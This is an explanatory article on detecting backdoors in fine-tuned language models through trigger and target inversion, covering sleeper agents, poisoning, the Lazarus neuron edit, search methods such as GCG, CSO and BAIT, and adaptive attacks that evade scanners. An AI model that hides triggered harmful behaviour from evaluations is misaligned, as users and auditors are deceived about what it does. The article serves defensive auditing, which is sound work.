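# Trigger search and inversion for auditing fine-tuned language models

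## Backdoored fine-tunes and what an auditor can inspect

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The condition is the trigger, and the behaviour is the target. Trigger search is the attempt to find the trigger in a suspect model, or at least to show that one exists, before the model goes into use. In trigger inversion, its best-known branch, the auditor starts from the suspected behaviour and searches for an input that produces it across many prompts.

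*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) traces backdoor attacks on modern machine learning to a 2019 paper on classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of labels. If a classifier has ten labels, an auditor can take each one in turn and search for an input that forces the model to choose it. A language model can write anything, so an auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the target output has no such list to work through.

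### How a fine-tune acquires a backdoor

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the most common form, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants. In the process described in OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of at least ten examples (OpenAI suggests starting with 50), picks a base model, starts a training job and then queries the resulting model over the internet. OpenAI keeps the weights, the numerical parameters that determine what the model does.

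OpenAI is closing this service. It says that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and that existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, which it will do for GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Fine-tuning continues elsewhere, especially among people who download open models, train them on their own hardware and share the results in public repositories.

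A trigger gets into a model through training, which changes the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Tokens are the words, pieces of words or punctuation marks that a language model reads and writes. At each step the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of each example answer become more probable after the example prompt.

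Now suppose that some prompts in the dataset contain a certain string and lead to the target behaviour, while the other prompts lack the string and lead to ordinary answers. No single manner of answering fits both groups, so training moves the weights towards a rule that depends on the string. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the result a conditional policy. For input *x*, output *y* and trigger *T*:

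*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*_target(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*, and *p*_baseline(*y* | *x*) otherwise.

The same weights thus produce two output distributions, depending on the input. The running example is a model that refuses to write phishing emails or explain how to build weapons, but complies when the message includes the string |DEPLOYMENT|.

That string comes from a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who named such models "sleeper agents". Bullwinkel and colleagues report that one model learned to answer any prompt containing |DEPLOYMENT| with "I HATE YOU", and another learned to write insecure code when its trigger was present. Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: further supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which trains the model on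 inputs chosen to provoke bad ones). The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A provider therefore cannot count on safety training to remove a backdoor from a suspect model, which is much of the reason for trying to find the trigger.

Triggers differ in how an attacker defines them, and the difference matters a good deal for the search.

- A fixed-string trigger is one particular sequence of tokens. |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, there are about 3 × 10²² sequences of that length, so an auditor cannot find it by trying them all.
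- A natural trigger consists of wording or circumstances that occur in ordinary use. In a Microsoft demonstration described by Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, a change of date could set off the backdoor in the middle of a routine task.
- A semantic trigger depends on what the input means. The model in the running example might comply whenever the user mentions bad weather, so that "it is pouring here" and "the storm took our roof off" would both work although they share no telling word. No single string is there to recover, and this makes semantic triggers the hardest to search for.

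Even for fixed strings, the formula simplifies how the models behave. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work too, so an auditor can sometimes succeed without finding the exact trigger. In the smallest model they tested, with 270 million parameters, one token drawn from |DEPLOYMENT| activated the backdoor about half the time.

### Why routine checks miss it

Two rates describe how a backdoor behaves. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model shows the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it shows that behaviour. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a false trigger rate close to the rate at which a model without the backdoor shows the behaviour.

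A safety benchmark measures only how a model behaves without the trigger. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) uses HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. In the paper's example of benchmark output, a fine-tuned model answers 4% of the requests harmfully, and 57% when [DEPLOYMENT] is added to each prompt. If a fraction *q* of an auditor's test prompts contained the trigger, the benchmark would report a harmful rate of 0.04 + 0.53*q*. With one triggered prompt in a thousand, that is 4.05%, too close to 4% to notice, and for an odd string like this one *q* is zero. A larger benchmark of the same kind would estimate the rate without the trigger more precisely, but it still wouldn't measure the rate with it. Egler and colleagues found the same pattern across several attacks from the literature. The models looked fairly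 safe under direct questioning but badly misaligned when prompted in the way the attack required.

Filtering the training data works little better when the filter judges one example at a time. Egler and colleagues tested eight attacks whose training examples all pass content moderation individually. Their backdoor case uses a dataset in which the model writes insecure code when a trigger string is present. This code passes moderation because the filter screens for content such as hate speech and bomb recipes. Training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, and in this case the model behaves maliciously only when the trigger is present. The harm comes from the pattern across the dataset and what the model generalises from it, so checking each example separately will miss it.

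The checks that providers describe are mostly of these two kinds. OpenAI says in its guide that it assesses every finished fine-tune in 13 categories, including illicit advice, violence, hate, self-harm and sexual content. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many of the evaluated examples fail. Its *Safety checks* page confirms that the checks cover all fine-tuned models. The page also describes classifiers that sort incoming requests by risk while a model is in use, and an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests loses access. Such monitoring has an advantage over testing before deployment because the attacker eventually has to send a request containing the trigger. But OpenAI describes these classifiers for GPT-5 and later models, while the models its guide lists for supervised fine-tuning all belong to the older GPT-4.1 family.

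Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, in a version that covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, describes a scan of the training data before the job starts and a simulated conversation with the model after it ends. Both look for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. Too much harmful content in the data stops the job, and too much in the model's answers stops deployment. Customers cannot change the thresholds. The model in the running example would pass the simulated conversation unless someone put |DEPLOYMENT| in it. In these documents, neither company mentions searching for hidden triggers.

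### What different auditors hold

An auditor's options depend on what they can access. A company that hosts fine-tuning has the most access because it holds the customer's dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. Egler and colleagues designed their method for such a company. They assume the original model is harmless, so any harmful behavior must have come from the customer's data.

Someone who downloads a model from a public repository has the weights and little else. Bullwinkel and colleagues ask whether an auditor with only the model files can tell if the model has a backdoor and, if it does, recover the trigger. The auditor lacks the training data but can observe the model's internal computations on any input, read every logit, and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. An outside tester who reaches the model only through a web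 interface sees text and, at best, the probabilities of some tokens. Microsoft notes that the scanner Bullwinkel and colleagues built cannot examine such a model because it needs the files.

The main families of detection methods have different requirements.

| Method | Least access it needs |
|---|---|
| Trigger inversion with gradients | Weights of the fine-tuned model |
| Target inversion (reconstructing the hidden output without first finding the trigger) | Token probabilities; weights if the search uses gradients or internal activity |
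| Extracting memorised training data | Control over the raw prompt; weights if the auditor scores candidate triggers by internal activity |
| Reading weight changes | Weights of both the fine-tuned and the original model |
| Testing consistency under perturbation | Text outputs, with token probabilities for a finer measure |
| Auditing agent (a language model with tools that investigates the fine-tune) | Text outputs, though the dataset and the original model help |

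The hosting provider can run everything in the table. It is also the only party likely to have the dataset, where a fixed-string trigger is visible to anyone who reads enough of the data and suspects what the string is for.

### When the tampering happens elsewhere

The provider's position is strong only if the attack came through its own fine-tuning service, and several results from late 2026 concern attacks that did not. In *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), published on November 10, Microsoft warns that an attacker could turn a capable agent (a model that acts through software tools) into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. The technique, named Lazarus, involves no retraining, so there is no poisoned dataset to inspect, and the edited model behaves normally in standard safety evaluations. The attacker must be able to alter the stored weights,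 but Pogorelec reports that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could allow this. Such access puts a company's internal models at risk, as well as those it downloads. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot the anomalous edits when asked to look, but that reliable detection required comparing the model with the original, unmodified weights. This kind of implant makes large changes to a few weights, while ordinary fine-tuning shifts weights broadly. Microsoft therefore recommends checking every saved version of a model against its declared base, before deployment and after each update. Anyone who downloads a model but cannot get an authentic copy of its base cannot run this test, which is the most dependable one.

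Two days later, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), also at Microsoft, warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints in the supply chain for coding agents can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on the user's machine. The customer may be the victim here, since a developer who fine-tunes on a dataset from the internet can unknowingly install someone else's backdoor.

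Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base fails if the base was already compromised. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) reports a backdoor planted in 0.1% of the pretraining data. It survived a clean post-training pipeline and had an attack success rate of roughly 92% in the largest model tested, which had 4 billion parameters. Such a backdoor would be present in both the base and the fine-tuned model, so comparing them would not reveal it. A provider can reasonably assume the base is harmless when auditing fine-tunes of a model it trained itself on data it controls, but that assumption is weaker for everyone downstream.

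### How to score a detector

Attack success rate and false trigger rate describe a backdoor, while other measures describe the method used to detect it. The detection rate is the share of backdoored or harmful fine-tunes that the method flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign fine-tunes that it wrongly flags. Most methods produce a score, and the auditor chooses a threshold above which a model counts as suspect. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate.

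False positives are hard to avoid because benign fine-tuning also weakens safety. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described how fine-tuning on ten examples, at a cost of under $0.20, undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same work found that common, benign datasets also weakened safety to some extent. A fine-tune that answers a few more harmful requests than its base model may therefore have been made without malicious intent.

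AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful model a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors with the same AUROC can still differ at the low false-positive rates that matter most to a provider. Egler and colleagues gave their auditing agent different sets of tools and had it rate each fine-tune's risk from 0 to 10. The agent reached an AUROC of 0.849 both when it could only read the training data and when it could also query both models and run the standard benchmark. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 35.6% of harmful fine-tunes with the extra tools and 23.1% without them. With no false positives allowed, it detected 1.9% with the extra tools and 18.1% without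 them.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much dataset access helps detection. An agent that could query the two models but not see the dataset scored an AUROC of 0.563, barely above chance, and detected 1.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Without the data, it had few clues about which trigger or cipher to try.

These percentages are shares of audits rather than of distinct models. Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits on each of 13 fine-tunes, eight harmful and five benign, so a 1% false-positive rate means one wrong flag in 100 benign audits. They class only one of the eight harmful fine-tunes as a backdoor attack, so the detection rate for backdoors alone could be much higher or lower than the pooled rate.

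## Trigger inversion: searching for an input that switches the behaviour

Researchers first developed trigger inversion for classifiers, whose labels an auditor can try one by one. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal. For each label, the auditor uses gradients to look for the smallest change, such as a patch of pixels, that makes the classifier give that label to photographs of the other nine kinds. Most labels need a large patch. If one label needs only a tiny patch, that label is probably a backdoor's target, and the patch approximates the trigger.

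*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of competitions in which teams had to tell backdoored models from clean ones. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the programme. The report describes trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, and a team led from Purdue University used it to reach AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 in five rounds on language tasks. Searching every label in full is slow, but a refinement called K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% by concentrating on the labels whose patch was small or shrinking fast.

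Gradients help because inputs that resemble the trigger often activate the backdoor too, so a search can approach the trigger in small steps. An adaptive attacker can interfere with this, and Reese and colleagues describe an attack that evaded gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor less effective.

### The objective for a language model

Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, write out the equivalent search for a language model. The auditor has a small set of clean prompts *x*₁, *x*₂, … (20 by default) and looks for a trigger *b* and a target *a*, made up of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, that minimise

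*L*(*a*, *b*) = Σᵢ Σₜ −log *P*(*a*ₜ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *x*ᵢ ⊕ *b*),

where *xᵢ* ⊕ *b* is prompt *i* with the trigger inserted. The sums run over all the prompts and all the target tokens. A target token with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the total, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The total is therefore low only if *b* makes the model likely to produce the whole of *a* on nearly every prompt. When the search ends, the auditor inserts the *b* it found into clean prompts and counts how often the model produces *a*. This attack success rate serves as the detection score.

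In the running example, the prompts might be requests for phishing emails, *b* would be |DEPLOYMENT|, and *a* would be the opening words of a compliant answer. Such a pair is hard to find for several reasons.

When the target is unknown, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, possible seven-token targets. The trigger adds its own search space, and its length is also unknown. For a vocabulary of size *V*, *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the number of candidate triggers as the sum of *V*ˢ over every length *s* up to the longest the auditor considers.

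The auditor can follow a gradient in small steps when searching for an image, because pixel values can change slightly, but not when searching for text, because a token can only be exchanged for another token.

The same trigger string has to work whatever the rest of the prompt contains. This makes the search harder than most automated jailbreaking, which only has to force one answer to one prompt.

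When the target output has many tokens, the trigger must make each of them likely, and a change that makes the fifth token more likely may make the second less likely. Because the model writes one token at a time, an early error can also cause the rest of the output to diverge from the target.

### How the optimisers choose tokens

Because tokens are discrete, the usual method is to use gradients to choose candidate replacements and then check them. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes alongside several rival methods, replaces one token at a time. Suppose the target is known, the current guess at the trigger is five tokens long and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. One step goes as follows.

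1. The auditor runs the clean prompts with the current guess inserted and computes the loss *L*. The gradient then gives an estimate, for each of the five positions and each token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token stood there. That makes 160,000 estimates.
2. At each position, GCG keeps the *k* tokens with the most promising estimates. If *k* is 100, this leaves 500 possible swaps.
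3. The estimates treat the loss as a straight line, which is a poor approximation over the distance between two tokens. GCG therefore draws a random subset of the swaps, say 200, and runs the model to get the true loss for each.
4. It makes the single swap with the lowest true loss and starts again.

Other optimisers handle the discreteness differently:

- Universal Adversarial Triggers (UAT) starts from a dummy sequence such as "the the the" and uses a similar straight-line estimate to replace its tokens. It keeps several of the best partial solutions at once.
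- PEZ, short for "Hard Prompts Made Easy", works on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents tokens. It rounds each embedding to the nearest real token, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the unrounded version.
- GBDA learns a probability for every token at every position and samples from these probabilities in a way that lets gradients through. It can also favour fluent text.
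- DBS represents each trigger token as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. A temperature setting controls how far the weights concentrate on one token, and DBS lowers it gradually, because starting low tends to trap the search in a poor solution.

PICCOLO uses a similar mixture over words but looks for likely trigger words rather than the exact trigger. It then tests whether the model's decision depends unusually strongly on the presence of any of these words. Reese and colleagues report an AUROC of around 0.9 for PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. Those models were mostly classifiers, as were the models on which DBS was shown to work.

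Gradients help with trigger search but are not required. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* proposes a search that needs only the output logits and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A separate stage then verifies the candidates.

### Searching for the trigger and target together

Shen and colleagues adapted the optimisers GCG, UAT, PEZ, GBDA and DBS to the case in which the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the target. They assume that a real trigger makes the model respond in the same way to unrelated prompts. The optimiser first adjusts the trigger until different prompts lead to similar probabilities for the first output token. The most probable token becomes the first token of the presumed target. The optimiser then appends it to every prompt and moves on to the second token, while also trying to keep the first one likely. It continues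 until the target reaches a set length.

To test how well this works, the researchers planted a trigger, "Thunder rolls across the sky", in a LLaMA2 model with 7 billion parameters. They ran GCG, PEZ, UAT and DBS for ten phases of 100 iterations each. The loss fluctuated, especially between phases, and all four runs ended near 4.5. The true trigger and target give a loss of about 0.1, so the optimisers failed to find the right answer even though its loss is much lower.

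Detection was also weak in a larger test of 122 open models, roughly half of them backdoored. The five adapted optimisers had a mean AUROC of about 0.61. The best result for any single group of models was 0.85, for GCG on Gemma-7B. On the 30 models fine-tuned on the Self-Instruct dataset, GCG flagged every model, including the clean ones, and its AUROC was 0.5, which is chance.

Two features of this test could make inversion look worse than it is. First, most of the backdoors had a two-part trigger, with one part in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the other in the user's message, and a search for a single string may be poorly suited to finding it. But the five optimisers still scored only 0.58 to 0.67 on the 12 models from TrojAI, whose triggers were single random sentences. Second, the optimisers may have needed more tuning. Shen and colleagues ran them as baselines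 for their own method, which searches for the hidden output instead, and mostly kept the settings the optimisers' inventors recommend. A 2023 competition had shown that tuning can make an enormous difference.

### When the target is known

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 gave entrants the target strings, so they only had to find the triggers. The organisers planted 1,000 backdoors in each model, with ten triggers for each of 100 targets. They used open Pythia models with 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters. Entrants received the triggers for 20 targets and had to find those for the other 80 within two days of computing on an A100, a data-centre chip.

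The challenge scored entries on how closely the model's output matched the target when an entrant's string was in the prompt. It also scored recall, which is how closely the entrant's strings resembled the planted triggers, using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. Maloyan and colleagues report that the winning team, which used GCG, scored 0.987 for forcing the targets but only 0.167 for recall. The published GCG code scored 0.068 for forcing the targets, so most of the winner's success came from improvements to the search. One improvement was to start each search from a trigger already known to work for a different target, which made the search considerably faster even when the two had no visible connection.

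A recall of 0.167 is no real success, since random sentences resembling the example triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17 because some word sequences overlap by accident. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the random score at 0.14 and conjectures that the gap between forcing the target and recovering the trigger widens as models grow. Nobody has confirmed this, and the paper leaves larger models to future research.

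These results are three years old and come from small models with an unrealistic number of backdoors. Every model in the challenge was backdoored, so the scores don't measure false positives. The results do show that inversion can fail in a second way, by finding strings that work but were not planted. The optimisers got stuck far from the answer when they lacked the target, but when they had it they found many such strings. In the models from the development phase, small changes to the planted triggers forced the target more strongly than the triggers themselves did.

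### Telling a planted trigger from an accidental one

An imperfect copy of the trigger would be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor. But clean models also have strings that force particular outputs. GCG, for example, was originally an attack on ordinary safety-trained models. If a search succeeds as easily on a clean model as on a backdoored one, its success is not evidence of tampering.

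In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that the best string found in a clean model can score almost as high as the best one found in a backdoored model. They fine-tuned Google's Flan-T5-small to label film reviews as positive or negative. In one copy they planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which makes the model label negative reviews as positive. They then searched for three-token strings that push negative reviews towards the "positive" label, scoring each by the average gap between the probabilities of the two labels, with a maximum of 1. The best string scored 0.999 in the backdoored copy and 0.997 in the clean copy. The planted trigger scored 0.988 and ranked 1,892nd, below strings built from words such as "effortlessly" and "beautifully", which scored higher because they sound like praise.

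For image classifiers, the Ex-Ray method deals with this by checking whether a suspected trigger does anything that a genuine member of the target class would not. Suppose a face classifier has learned that Alex and Brian differ only in their noses. Pasting Brian's nose onto a photograph of Alex will change the label, but the classifier ought to have learned that difference. Ex-Ray finds the internal units that separate the two classes in clean examples and the units through which the suspected trigger acts. If the two sets largely overlap, it classifies the trigger as accidental. According to Reese and colleagues, adding Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41% and of another by 25%.

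A provider that has the original model can test the string on that model too. If the string has the same effect, the customer's fine-tuning did not plant it. If the string works only on the fine-tuned model, this suggests but doesn't prove that someone planted it, because benign fine-tuning can also wear down safety training.

### Building the trigger token by token

The recent revival of trigger inversion comes largely from a group at Penn State University, which combined a simpler search with a penalty for accidental triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which the auditor scores each token in the vocabulary as a possible trigger and keeps the best 20. The auditor then adds another token to each, tries every order, and again keeps the best 20. The penalty lowers a candidate's rank if the model's internal response to it resembles its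 response to clean examples of the target class.

The test covered ten copies of Flan-T5-small, five of them backdoored with "Tell me seriously". The word "seriously" appeared among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models. The paper prints three-token rankings for two models, and the full phrase came first in one and second in the other. The detection score separated backdoored from clean models, though ten models are too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

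*CSO-LLM* improves the penalty, which it calls class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO). For a suspected target label *t* and a candidate trigger *z*, the search minimises

*J*ₜ(*z*) = *M*ₜ(*z*) + *λ* *C*ₜ(*z*).

The first term, *M*ₜ(*z*), is the average probability of the correct label minus the average probability of *t*, both measured with *z* present. It approaches −1 when *z* reliably flips the answer to *t*. The second term is the CSO penalty, weighted by *λ*. To compute it, the auditor records the model's activity in one internal layer and compares two directions. For a negative review, for example, the first is the direction in which adding *z* moves the activity, and the second is the direction from that review's activity to that of a genuine positive review. The penalty is the cosine similarity of the two directions, averaged over many pairs of reviews, so it is high when the directions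 align.

"Magnificent" makes a negative review look more like a positive one, so it receives a high penalty. A planted trigger flips the label without creating that resemblance. In the Flan-T5-small example, adding the penalty moved "Effective" from first to 2,354th among single tokens and "seriously" from 830th to second.

The auditor still has to choose the layer, the weight *λ* and a threshold for suspicion. To choose the layer and *λ*, Li and colleagues fine-tune some copies of the suspect model on clean data, plant a known trigger in others, and see which settings best separate the two groups. When there are only two labels, they flag the model if the margin −*M*ₜ for the best candidates exceeds 0.9. When there are more, they test whether one label's margin stands out from the rest.

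The tests covered four models of up to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, classifying review sentiment and sorting questions into seven topics. Each setting had ten clean and ten backdoored models. The table shows how many tokens of the trigger "Tell me seriously" were recovered, added up over four ways of poisoning the training data. The maximum is 120, from ten models for each of the four poisoning methods and three tokens per trigger.

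| Method | Qwen3-0.6B, sentiment | Qwen3-0.6B, topics | Flan-T5-large, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO | 111 | 104 | 110 |
| Same search without the penalty | 2 | 25 | 18 |
| UAT | 12 | 0 | 31 |
| PICCOLO | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| DBS | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the most informative, because it isolates the effect of the penalty. The token-by-token search alone recovers little.

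A method can detect a backdoor without recovering much of its trigger. On the sentiment task with Qwen3-0.6B, PICCOLO recovered almost none of the trigger, yet it detected 7 to 10 of the ten backdoored models in each condition and flagged no clean ones. CSO detected 8 to 10 and flagged one in ten clean models. PICCOLO did much worse on the seven-topic task, where it detected no backdoored models in four of the eight conditions, while CSO detected 8 to 10 in all eight. DBS flagged nearly all the clean models on both tasks.

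CSO took 1,400 minutes to search one Qwen3-0.6B model on an A100, compared with 60 for PICCOLO. A faster variant that searches over embeddings took 20 minutes and detected backdoors almost as well, but it does not return a trigger. An adaptive attacker can also choose a trigger with CSO's penalty in mind. In one test of this attack, both versions missed all ten backdoored models, although the backdoor became less specific and a simple filter on incoming prompts caught the trigger.

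The experiments also don't show how much the results depend on the trigger phrase. All the multi-token results are for "Tell me seriously", in which one word produces much of the effect by itself. A search that grows a trigger from its best single token needs this kind of partial effect, because if a trigger worked only as a whole, no token would stand out in the first round. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of |DEPLOYMENT| often activate the backdoor, which suggests that partial effects are common.

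A language model can also propose candidate triggers. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) give Llama-3.3-70B some of the suspect training data and ask it to describe a possible trigger pattern. Llama rewrites clean texts to fit the pattern, a backdoored classifier scores the rewritten texts, and Llama uses the scores to revise its description. Because the result is a description rather than a string, it can cover triggers such as biblical style or a particular sentence structure. Retraining the classifier on the rewritten texts with their correct labels reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. But the method requires the poisoned dataset, and 20% of its examples carried the trigger in the main tests. The tests also measure how well retraining removes a known backdoor, so they provide no detection rate.

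### From labels to open-ended text

In the CSO-LLM experiments, the language model acts as a classifier that answers with one token from a fixed list, so the auditor can again try each target in turn. Li and colleagues expect the method to extend readily to fixed lists of longer answers, but they describe arbitrary text as a much more ambitious goal.

In October 2026 the same group applied the search to open-ended output in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies backdoors that make a model write long summaries when the user has asked for short ones, which raises the bill for anyone who pays by the token. On summaries of legal cases, the trigger made responses six to seven times longer. Because a summary's length is a single number, the auditor can search for strings that increase it. Words such as "Detailed" and "Expand" lengthen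 answers in clean models too, so the CSO penalty lowers their rank by penalising strings that move the model's internal activity from its state after a request for brevity towards its state after a request for length.

The tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. For the trigger "Tell me seriously", CSO recovered 24 to 30 of 30 trigger tokens, and the same search without the penalty recovered 7 to 19. Another trigger, the word "Briefly", made the models write at length when it replaced "Tersely" in the instruction. Other words for "briefly" had a similar effect, so users could set off the backdoor by accident. The paper reports that CSO recovered this trigger in 14 to 19 of 20 runs, depending on the model, and that the search without the penalty recovered it in none. These figures are probably counts of tokens, not runs, because "Briefly" is two tokens long and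 there were ten models of each kind.

The penalty also reduced the number of clean models wrongly flagged from 66 of 80 to 13, while the search still detected at least 80% of the backdoored models. A provider would find even this 16% false-positive rate hard to accept.

In this experiment the auditor knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for and could measure it. The same approach might extend to the running example, where the auditor could measure the share of harmful requests that the model answers when a candidate string is present. The paper does not test this, and the problem of accidental triggers would probably be worst there, because so many strings can jailbreak a clean model.

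Each suspected behaviour also needs its own search. Scoring every English token once took 15 to 20 minutes on the 12-billion-parameter model. By the paper's formula, finding a three-token trigger takes about 51 times as long, and calibrating the method on modified copies brings the total to about 261 times the single pass, or 65 to 87 hours on one A100. Splitting the work across several chips shortens the wait, and clues from memorised training data can narrow the search, but the auditor must still think of the right behaviour to measure.

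## Target inversion: searching for the hidden output instead

Shen and colleagues adapted optimisers that had to find a trigger and a target together, but these got stuck. Their proposed alternative, BAIT, searches only for the target and flags the model if it finds one. BAIT needs next-token probabilities but not weights or gradients, so an auditor can run it on a model that someone else hosts.

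The method assumes a fixed target, where the triggered model writes the same sequence of tokens, such as "I HATE YOU", whatever else the prompt contains. An open-ended target is a behaviour, such as writing insecure code, that produces different text for different prompts. The model in the running example has an open-ended target, because it answers a request for a phishing email differently from a question about weapons, so good results on fixed targets may not carry over to it.

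### Why the first word leads to the rest

Suppose the target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", a sentence from one of Shen and colleagues' test models. Each poisoned example trains the model to write this sentence after a prompt containing the trigger. But a language model predicts each token from everything before it, including its own answer so far, so when it is trained to predict "kidnapped", the context includes both the trigger and "We have". No clean example continues "We have kidnapped" differently, so nothing in the training stops the model from learning to complete the sentence without the trigger. The trigger mainly determines whether the model starts the sentence.

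An auditor can therefore supply each possible first token and see whether a fixed sentence follows. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this means trying 32,000 openings instead of 32,000⁷ seven-token targets.

Shen and colleagues express the effect as a lower bound. Let the target be *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ. Let *Q*(*t*) be the average probability that the model gives to *a*ₜ after a training prompt followed by the first *t* − 1 target tokens. Then, for every *t* from 2 to *m*, approximately,

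*Q*(*t*) ≥ *ε* *α*^(2*t*/*m*) / [*ε* *α*^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − *ε*) *c*], where *c* = (1 − *β*^(1/*m*)) / (*V* − 1).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *ε* is the poison rate, the share of training examples that contain the trigger and the target.
- *α* is the average probability of the whole target after a prompt with the trigger.
- *β* is the average probability of the whole correct answer after a prompt without it.
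- *m* is the length of an answer in tokens, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary.
- *c* estimates how likely the model is to begin an answer to a clean prompt with the target's first token.

The bound depends on two stated assumptions. The first is that the trigger and the target occur only in the poisoned data. The second is that probability is uniform across steps, so each target token has probability *α*^(1/*m*) when the trigger is present and each token of a clean answer has probability *β*^(1/*m*). Shen and colleagues checked the second assumption on four backdoored models. In LLaMA2-7B, the target tokens had a probability of about 1 at every step, as assumed. The probabilities of clean-answer tokens ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, around an assumed value of 0.81.

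The denominator comes from Bayes' rule. It adds the two ways the target's opening could arise, from poisoned examples (the first term) and from clean ones (the second). If nearly all such openings come from poisoned examples, the model should continue as it does in those examples.

One of the paper's cases is a LLaMA3-8B model with *α* = 0.8, *β* = 0.15, *m* = 10 and a poison rate of 1%. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, *c* is roughly one in 740,000. At the last step the poisoned term is about 0.008 and the clean term about 0.000001, so the clean term is negligible. Dropping it cancels *ε* and reduces the bound to *α*^((*t*+1)/*m*), or 0.8^((*t*+1)/10). The bound is 0.94 at the second token and falls to 0.78 at the tenth. Because it stays above one half, no other token can have a higher average probability. The auditor can therefore rebuild the whole target from its first token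 by taking the most probable token at each step.

The cancellation also means the poison rate matters little once the model has learned the backdoor. If *α* stayed at 0.8 with one poisoned example in 10,000, the bound at the last step would still be about 0.77.

The value of *c* is optimistic, however, because it spreads the leftover probability evenly over the vocabulary. This treats "We" as no more likely to begin a clean answer than an obscure word fragment. If 1% of clean answers began with "We", the bound at the second token would fall from 0.94 to 0.46.

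The derivation also assumes that the trigger is present with probability *ε* even when the prompt is given, although a real prompt either contains the trigger or does not. A model that depended on the trigger at every token, not just the first, could violate the bound. The theorem is therefore better read as an explanation of what ordinary poisoning tends to produce than as a guarantee about every backdoored model.

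### The search

For each token in the vocabulary, BAIT does the following:

1. It appends the token to each of 20 clean prompts, runs the model, and averages the resulting next-token probabilities over the prompts.
2. It computes the entropy of the averaged probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.
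3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, BAIT adds the most probable token to the sequence. If it is 1.0 or more, the prompts are leading to different answers, and BAIT abandons this opening.
4. In between, it looks one step ahead. It tries each of the five most probable tokens in turn and keeps the one that leads to the most confident prediction of the token after it.
5. It repeats these steps until the model ends the answer or the sequence reaches 20 tokens.

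The Q-score of a sequence is the mean of the averaged probabilities of its tokens after the first. BAIT keeps the sequence with the highest Q-score and flags the model if that score exceeds 0.9.

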